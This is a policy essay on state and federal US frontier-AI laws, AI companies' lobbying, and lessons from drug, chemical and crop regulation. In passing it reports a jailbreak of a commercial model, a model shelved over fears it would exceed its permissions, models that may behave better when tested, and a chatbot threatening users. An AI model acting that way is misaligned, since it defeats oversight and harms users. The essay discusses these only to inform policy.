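In 2024 OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have required independent audits of AI developers, but two years later it endorsed an Illinois bill that requires such audits. Other AI companies have also come to support some safety laws, usually on condition that the rules stay close to what the companies already do or are the same nationwide.

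### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In its final form, it would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit.

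OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against Senator Scott Wiener's California bill to regulate AI, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. He wanted Congress to set such rules instead, but Congress was not close to passing any. Developers who give their models away objected more specifically that they can't control what other people do with the copies.

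Eight members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, partly because it did not address present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. This objection was weak because California already had laws on both, and a law on catastrophes would not have stopped the state from passing more.

Anthropic offered conditional support for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked lawmakers to drop a planned state agency for frontier models, and to punish companies for catastrophes instead of prescribing safety practices in advance. The next month lawmakers removed the agency and the criminal penalties, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

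Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this strategy in December 2026 in a post that appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said he had worked on the bill for many hours a day over several weeks because he expected a veto unless at least one large AI company became neutral. He tried to soften the other companies' opposition and thinks he almost succeeded, but they still found the amended bill too strict. He also said an investor had threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill completely.

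Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a model in risky settings. Amodei may be right that the original bill had no chance, but the amendments weakened it without winning over its main opponents or preventing the veto.

### Three state laws

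Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and in September 2025 he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. They must also report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and send summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally.

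SB 1047 would have set a standard of care that a court could apply, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to state its own standard and follow it.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought the law close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

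Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Bill or law | Status | Serious incidents | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Report within 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 |
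| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Report within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Report within 72 hours | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Report required | Yearly from 2028 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI and Meta did not endorse the bill but welcomed it after it became law. An earlier version had included independent audits. Amodei says that Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, but that Wiener had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral.

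*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern more widely: the strictest bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did.

### OpenAI's path to "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models. By March 2025 the company was proposing a voluntary federal partnership that would replace state rules on frontier models.

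In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI had already signed the code and agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, evaluate its models, so the proposal would have added nothing to its obligations.

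In the letter, OpenAI repeated familiar arguments about a patchwork of state laws and competition with China. It also compared state AI rules to a 1970 California environmental law that later made housing much harder to build. That law is a fair example of a rule that did unforeseen harm. But OpenAI also urged California to exempt small developers, and SB 53 exempts them from its main duties. SB 53 also lets the state recognise equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but California did not accept the rest of the proposal.

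OpenAI then changed its strategy. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a plan he calls "reverse federalism". It has three steps:

1. Several large states pass nearly identical laws.
2. Companies follow those laws everywhere, which creates a national standard in practice.
3. Congress turns that standard into federal law.

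Lehane said the plan copied the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists secured similar laws in many states while Congress failed to act. The plan was clearly a form of hedging, since he said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway and the only question was "what kind" of rules they would adopt.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both California bills and had pressed Hochul to align New York's law with California's. Lehane said he had been particularly successful in working through the two governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered the governor's decisions. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin for documents about SB 53, so he is not a neutral witness, but the changes to the RAISE Act fit his account.

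Support for the Illinois law is harder to dismiss as self-serving. Calvin had expected OpenAI to lobby for a copy of the New York and California laws without audits, and said its endorsement of SB 315 looked like a "deliberate reset". Anthropic had backed a competing bill, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*. Amodei now says that Anthropic played a key part in passing the strongest state law in the country.

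In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for the third step. Congress would adopt the common elements of the three state laws and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The blueprint also goes beyond the state laws by requiring CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause. She notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. American chemicals law let new products through by default in much the same way until 2016. The protection the evaluation offers would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff.

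Khan's main concern is that preemption could remove state laws before the federal rules replacing them work. Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but no agreed methods exist yet for measuring two of the main risks, loss of control over a model and AI systems that speed up their own development. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in operation. The 2016 chemicals bargain did something similar by making most preemption depend on the EPA acting first.

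OpenAI also wants to limit what states do in the meantime. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company warns of "policy creep" and says that states should not conduct highly technical reviews of models. That is reasonable where a review requires classified information, since only the federal government has access to it. But a state can require a company to hire an outside auditor, as Illinois has done, without doing any technical review itself.

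### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill has had three versions, which differ mostly in how they treat state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first in June 2026 as a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The affected laws included the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

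Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

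The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report on each new model and on critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
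- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

The tiers address the argument that safety rules are too heavy a burden for start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves smaller ones free to build new technology.

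The bill also defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a version of the fourth premise of the argument from innovation, that the lost products are worth more than the harm prevented. The licensed organisations would have to weigh a likely commercial benefit against a small chance of many deaths, and they could easily disagree with one another.

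If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it, initially for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have the burden of proof. Fines would be up to $10 million per violation per day for ignoring an order and up to $1 million per day for breaching the ordinary duties. A single 30-day breach of those duties could therefore bring a fine of $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

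The July bill narrowed preemption to new state duties on audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. This won over several critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had judged the June draft the best federal proposal so far, but harmful overall because of its preemption (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). In *What They’re Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, he calls the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, also welcomed it. The consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill because of the narrower preemption, according to Trahan's office. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised it but asked, like Khan, that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements are ready.

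Trahan's list of supporters included neither an AI company nor the trade group CCIA. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a third version, which changes the clause to floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive.

This change removes the safety groups' main objection, but also most of what companies hoped to gain from a federal law. A floor would give companies common definitions and might make some states see less need to legislate, but California could still go further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. It will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will have a House majority.

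### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic's conditions for preemption became stricter as AI advanced. In 2025 Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws but accepted that a national disclosure standard could later override state rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A year later Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the company's strongest proposals. Even then, Anthropic wanted preemption to cover only the functions that the federal law takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks.

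The framework applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator review it. The framework also says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and offers several options, including lawsuits and direct orders from an agency.

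In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No other agency could have suspended a model. The draft would also have preempted state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

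*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves instead of needing a licence. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not the harm from leaving the model available. States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

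Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices, and promised to revise its language on preemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's defence of the court procedure, which was that courts should act quickly in an emergency but also guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz answers that some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible, so the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue about it afterwards.

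Amodei has since admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and that he had not read the draft. He still denies any difference between what Anthropic publishes and what it lobbies for, but the draft does not support that claim. Under the framework, Congress may preempt state laws only in exchange for the strongest measures. The draft combined broad preemption with one of the weaker ways to block a model, and it did not require evaluators to be licensed.

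Amodei also argues that rules which sound lenient can be strict in practice. He says an agency with unlimited power over releases may become lax because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous procedure, whereas one that must justify its decisions in court will be more careful. But having to defend its decisions in court can also lead an agency to give up, as the EPA did for 25 years after it lost the asbestos case.

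In the post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei promised to support mandatory testing and audits, giving evaluators access similar to that of employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and the power to delay unsafe models. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. His proposals are close to the November version of the FRONTIER Act on preemption and stricter on some other points. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his latest proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

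### Google, Meta, Microsoft and investors

The other large companies have offered less support for regulation. Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025, and Meta called SB 53 a positive step only after it had passed. Both belong to the trade group CCIA, which lobbied against Connecticut's AI law. In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed federal licences for the most capable models, which would be stricter than any of the three state laws. But Microsoft has been much less visible than OpenAI or Anthropic in the disputes over those laws.

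Some AI companies' political spending shows more clearly what they want. Politico reports that political funds backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. Leading the Future, a fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch, spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. That same year, OpenAI praised the act as part of a national standard. Part of the fund's money came from Brockman rather than OpenAI, so the spending is weaker evidence of the company's position than a corporate donation would be. Still, a legislator considering a similar bill would have reason to expect well-funded opposition.

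Anthropic's donation to Public First Action matches its public support for stronger safeguards. Amodei describes the donation as a way to counter Leading the Future.

### Five questions applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

The table applies the five questions for judging an industry's offer of support to both companies.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What would it do anyway? | Publish a safety framework and let CAISI test its models | Publish a safety framework and risk reports |
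| What does it gain? | One national standard and protection from stricter states | Similar rules for its rivals and a reputation for safety |
| Does its support survive a refusal? | Yes for SB 53, but only after it became law | Yes for SB 53, which was weaker than it wanted |
| Do its allies lobby the same way? | No; its president funds opponents of state AI laws | Yes; the group it funds favours stronger safeguards |
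| What does it do after a law passes? | Treats the law as a model, but asks Congress to override the states | Seeks stricter laws elsewhere, but drafted a bill to override parts of them |

OpenAI would probably prefer no binding state rules, and it seems to support them mainly because it thinks it can't prevent them. Its endorsement of audits in Illinois is the best evidence against this reading. Even if the endorsement was strategic, it was useful to lawmakers because it made it harder for other companies to call audits unworkable.

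Anthropic has more often supported rules stricter than other companies would accept. Amodei says that SB 53 made it possible to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Critics suspect that such rules also protect Anthropic from competitors. The revenue and spending thresholds in its framework make it unlikely that the rules would hold back small start-ups. But Khan's warning about OpenAI's blueprint, that audits and evaluations can burden a company just as it grows large enough to compete, also applies here. The leaked draft is the strongest evidence against Anthropic, because it would have traded away state powers that the company had publicly defended four months earlier.

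### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but there is little evidence of its effects. Companies report serious incidents confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Hashim refers to a "summer of rogue AI incidents" in 2026, but the public can't yet check which of these incidents companies reported to the state, or how quickly.

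At least one dispute over compliance has become public. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards called for in its own published framework. OpenAI said it had complied with the law. The dispute shows how SB 53 can work without audits, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a plan it is legally bound to follow, though they have to rely largely on what the company discloses about that conduct.

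No large developer appears to have published what compliance costs. It is probably little compared with their revenue, since the law mostly requires documents that the leading companies already produced. The maximum fine is also small. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, one violation would cost at most:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have continued to release more capable models since SB 53 took effect. This is evidence against the claim that transparency rules alone would halt frontier development in California. It is only weak evidence about Kwon's forecast for SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks the audits and duty of care that opponents of SB 1047 had feared most. The audits in Illinois will be a better test of the cost, but they do not begin until 2028.

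## How far lessons from chemicals, crops and drugs apply to AI

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both appeal to the history of medicines. In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, proposed an approval system for AI like the FDA's, as Shibu reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Opponents answer that many people have died because drug approval is slow. AI differs from medicines in ways that weaken both arguments, and in some respects it is closer to chemicals or crops.

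| Feature of AI | Closest earlier case | Lesson that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on who uses a model and how | Industrial chemicals | A trial before sale can settle whether a product is safe |
| Companies can switch off models they host, but not downloaded copies | StarLink maize, for the copies | The first review is the only real chance to prevent harm |
| Models change within months | GM crops, which regulators approve one version at a time | Regulators have time for a long review |
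| One model has countless uses | Solvents such as methylene chloride | A regulator can weigh one benefit against one risk |
| The worst harm could be global | CFCs | Society can release a product first and learn from experience |
| Rival countries develop the same technology | CFCs | One country can wait and watch the others |

### Testing and withdrawal

A drug trial measures harm in the same kind of patients who will later take the drug. An AI developer can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but the damage depends on who obtains the model and how well others protect their computers. Industrial chemicals are similar to AI in this respect, because their danger depends on exposure as well as toxicity. The EPA lost its methylene chloride rule partly over evidence about exposure. A regulator that had to prove how people would misuse a model would face the same difficulty.

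A company can easily withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic had to take both models offline for everyone for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The United States, by contrast, took decades to ban the last uses of chrysotile asbestos. A mistake at the first review therefore matters less for hosted models than for chemicals, although a shutdown cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

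Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 and became the basis for many other models. StarLink maize was also used in ways its restrictions prohibited, but food companies could at least recall the taco shells that contained it. Checks before release therefore matter most for models that developers plan to make downloadable.

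### Speed and range of uses

The newsletter Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10–15 months that an AI model often lasts. The comparison is unfair to the FDA, because most of those years go on research and trials. The agency's own target for an ordinary drug is ten months. But even that would be very long for a model that lasts 15 months:

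10 months ÷ 15 months = 67%

A review of one month would take up much less:

1 month ÷ 15 months = 7%

Approval rules can also make products harder to update. The developers of Golden Rice lost years after committing to one version early. If every change to an AI model needed a new approval, companies would have less reason to improve it, even when a change would make it safer.

A British commission on AI in healthcare has proposed provisional approvals for medical devices, named after the L-plates that learner drivers display (Mills, 2026, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*). Makers would have to show that a device is safe in real use before getting full approval, and monitoring would continue in case its behaviour changed. The plan resembles the FDA's accelerated approval, so it would also need a way to stop companies from delaying the final proof.

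A general-purpose model also has far more uses than a drug, or even than methylene chloride, which had 53 for the EPA to examine. *Out of Control* objects that an approval system would delay all of a model's useful uses because of a few dangerous ones. But a regulator does not have to review every use. It could check the most capable models for a few catastrophic risks and leave hiring or medical software to rules for those fields.

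### Catastrophic harm and rival countries

CFCs are a closer parallel to the worst risks of AI than drugs are. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, while CFCs damaged the ozone layer for everyone, and the layer will take decades to recover. But Molina and Rowland described a chemical process that other scientists could check, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend partly on what future models will be able to do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of such a catastrophe because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

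Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings. The example weakens the lesson of American GM crops, which farmers planted widely while evidence of their safety accumulated, but it does not show that an AI catastrophe is likely.

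The economist Talbot Page's argument for caution also assumes that the benefits given up are modest. The benefits of advanced AI may be large, since it could speed up diagnosis and the search for new drugs. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a better reason to test for particular dangers than to delay AI in general.

Europe could refuse to grow GM crops while importing animal feed and learning from the American experience. But a country that refuses to develop advanced AI is still exposed to attacks by people who use foreign models. Similarly, a country that stopped using CFCs was still exposed to the effects of other countries' emissions, a problem governments solved with a treaty. An AI treaty would be harder, because CFC producers could sell substitutes, whereas governments and companies want the capabilities that make advanced AI dangerous.

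### Proposals for drug-style approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. The White House soon softened this position. The order that Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to let the government assess their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials have since completed the framework for these assessments, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

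The previews are voluntary, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that refuse a preview to face retaliation. The government used export controls against Anthropic's models without first warning the industry that it might.

Others want approval to be compulsory. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it before the release of an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Certified Safe* (2024), a report favouring approval regulation, recommends introducing it in stages, with several preparatory steps before it applies to frontier models. Preparing first makes sense because requiring proof of safety is only useful if the regulator knows what would count as proof.

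### What would replace a clinical trial

The nearest equivalent of a controlled drug trial would be an experiment in which some people attempt a task with an AI model's help and others without it. It would measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that of existing tools. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wants regulators to understand this risk before they depart from existing rules. Researchers could not let volunteers build a real weapon, so they would have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

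A regulator could also ask for three kinds of test on the model itself:

- **Capability:** whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a practice computer network.
- **Safeguards:** whether specialists can get around its restrictions.
- **Conduct:** whether it stays within its permissions and reports accurately what it has done.

Such tests can find serious problems. OpenAI shelved its newest model in 2026 because testing raised concerns that it might not follow users' instructions or stay within its permissions, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

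Passing a test proves less than failing one. Anthropic told the public that it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that it was safe, but another company then reported the jailbreak. Tests also say little about rare failures. Suppose a model completes 10,000 realistic tasks without a serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as:

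3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

At 100 million requests a day, that would be:

100 million × 0.03% = 30,000 failures a day

Drug trials can also miss side effects, which is why doctors and companies report them after approval. With AI, though, a single failure could harm many people who never used the model. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

Some AI tests do not measure what their names suggest. Casper and colleagues cite 2024 research that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general abilities, so a higher score might mean only that the model was more capable. Approving a model on such a score would repeat the FDA's difficulty with surrogates, where a drug can improve a laboratory measurement without helping patients.

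The FDA doesn't always require evidence of better health either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the agency had cleared by December 2025. Only three devices had been through a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions:

3 ÷ 1,357 = 0.2%

The other devices are not necessarily harmful, but "FDA-style" can describe anything from large clinical trials to a comparison with a device already on sale. Anyone proposing FDA-style rules for AI therefore has to specify what evidence would be required.

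AI models may need less proof of effectiveness than drugs. Before 1962 doctors often could not tell whether a drug worked, but a programmer can usually see whether code written by a model runs. A patient who asks a model for medical advice cannot judge the answer so easily. It would therefore be better to require proof for particular uses than for a model as a whole.

### Delay and captured regulators

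Out of Control's main example of deadly delay is propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

Delaying an AI model would do much less harm if people could keep using the previous one. They would miss only the new model's improvements during the review, whereas some patients waiting for a drug have no good alternative. A 30-day review might therefore do little harm, but Khan warns that it would protect people only if the evaluator had enough staff to finish in time.

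One answer is to license several private evaluators. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Developers would avoid evaluators with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But they might prefer lenient ones, so the government would have to check the evaluators' work and withdraw licences when necessary.

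Industry could also gain influence over the regulator. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that approval could become "check-box certification" and create opportunities for capture. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises similar concerns about industry funding. Experience with the fees drug companies pay the FDA is mildly reassuring, since Olson found little sign that the fees themselves made drugs less safe. But the FDA could use clinical trials to resist pressure from companies, and an AI regulator would have less settled evidence.

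In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) worries more about politicians. He argues that the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up the company's commercial releases. The order against Fable makes this worry reasonable. But Cato, which opposes FDA-style approval, thinks the informal system is in some ways worse, because a process set up by Congress would include published reasons, a right of appeal and limits on officials' powers. The risk of political abuse is therefore also a reason to replace informal pressure with a law.

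Castro and Out of Control also compare AI models with speech, which American law rarely allows the government to approve in advance. This objection is strong against a rule on which opinions a model may express, but weaker against a test of whether it can break into a hospital's computers.

### Whether to wait for more evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI repeats an old delaying tactic. In debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries called for more research long after there was good reason to act. To show the resemblance, the researchers present three quotations without attribution and ask readers which are about AI. The quotations come from a doctor who testified on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

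The similarity between the quotations does not make the AI critics wrong. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, while there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. They also quote a former research head at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Such a demand does delay regulation when regulators must supply the proof, but when Congress demanded proof from drug companies in 1962, it delayed their products instead.

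Their better argument is that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a reason not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Regulators who wait for evidence that companies have no reason to collect or publish may wait indefinitely.

Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully met nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, by having an AI safety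 institute.

So Casper and colleagues disagree less with the group they criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, than the title of their paper suggests. Bommasani's group asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. It also supports a registry and incident reporting, though it doesn't say what regulators should do. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies. That is a good reason to examine the group's proposals closely, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong.

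The best argument for waiting is that an early rule can fix a mistaken assumption in law. After the 2018 court judgment on gene editing, Europe took eight years to change a GM law that treated the process of modification as the sign of risk. AI laws that use computing power or training cost as a sign of danger could make the same mistake. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022:

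($4.6 million − $0.45 million) ÷ $4.6 million = 90%

A fixed threshold could therefore miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for process rules by arguing that, at worst, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, but they overlook dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Still, a flawed reporting rule does less damage than a flawed ban, and the reports could help regulators correct the rule. Lawmakers can reduce the risk further by letting an agency update the threshold or setting an expiry date.

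### Racing to deregulate

Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up AI safety rules to win a technological race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions:

1. A temporary lead will last.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead brings more security than unregulated AI takes away.

Against the first, he cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, though the test exaggerates the convergence because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. The United States attracted almost 12 times as much private AI investment as China in 2024. The figures still suggest that rivals catch up in months or a few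 years, whatever each side spends.

His evidence against the second assumption is weaker. British financial firms that completed a regulatory sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as similar firms, but they may have been more promising to begin with. A survey he cites on investors' wish for clear rules is about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies rather than AI. The FDA has reviewed drugs faster since user fees were introduced, but this shows that a regulator can speed up, not that review is faster than no review. One of his own examples supports the assumption, since China's security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months. That example also shows that companies outside the United States face delays.

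On the third assumption, Abiri argues that in the near term deregulation would make cyberattacks easier, in the medium term it would bring biological weapons within more people's reach, and in the long term it would encourage companies to release systems they can't control.

Castro cites the same rapid spread of AI as a reason to oppose approval rules. If other countries will soon publish similar models that anyone can download, he argues, American rules will burden American companies without keeping the capabilities from criminals. He would rather improve computer security and fund more government testing. This is the best reply to Abiri on approval rules, but it also supports some regulation, because a delay of even a few months could give banks and hospitals time to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

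A short lead might also matter more in future than it did in 2024. Hinton says that people already use AI to improve AI. If these improvements compound, a short lead could grow instead of disappearing. That would weaken Abiri's evidence on the first assumption, but it would also make racing more dangerous, because developers would have less time to catch and correct mistakes. Abiri's article is therefore more convincing as an argument against abandoning safety rules altogether than as evidence that any particular rule has no drawbacks.

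### Famous cases and ordinary ones

Each side chooses examples that support its case. Casper and colleagues draw on disputes in which industry turned out to be wrong, while Out of Control cites beta blockers, AIDS drugs and early Covid-19 tests, where regulators were too slow. Both sets of examples are accurate enough, but like the European Environment Agency's case studies, neither shows how often warnings or regulators are wrong. Hazards that kill many people become famous, as do delays to products that later prove valuable, but few people write about a useless product that a regulator stopped or a harmless one that it approved on time.

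The histories of chemicals, drugs and GM crops are all biased toward large disputes, which leave better records than small ones. Studies that examine every case in a defined group, such as Carpenter's analysis of 1,034 drug approvals, are more reliable.

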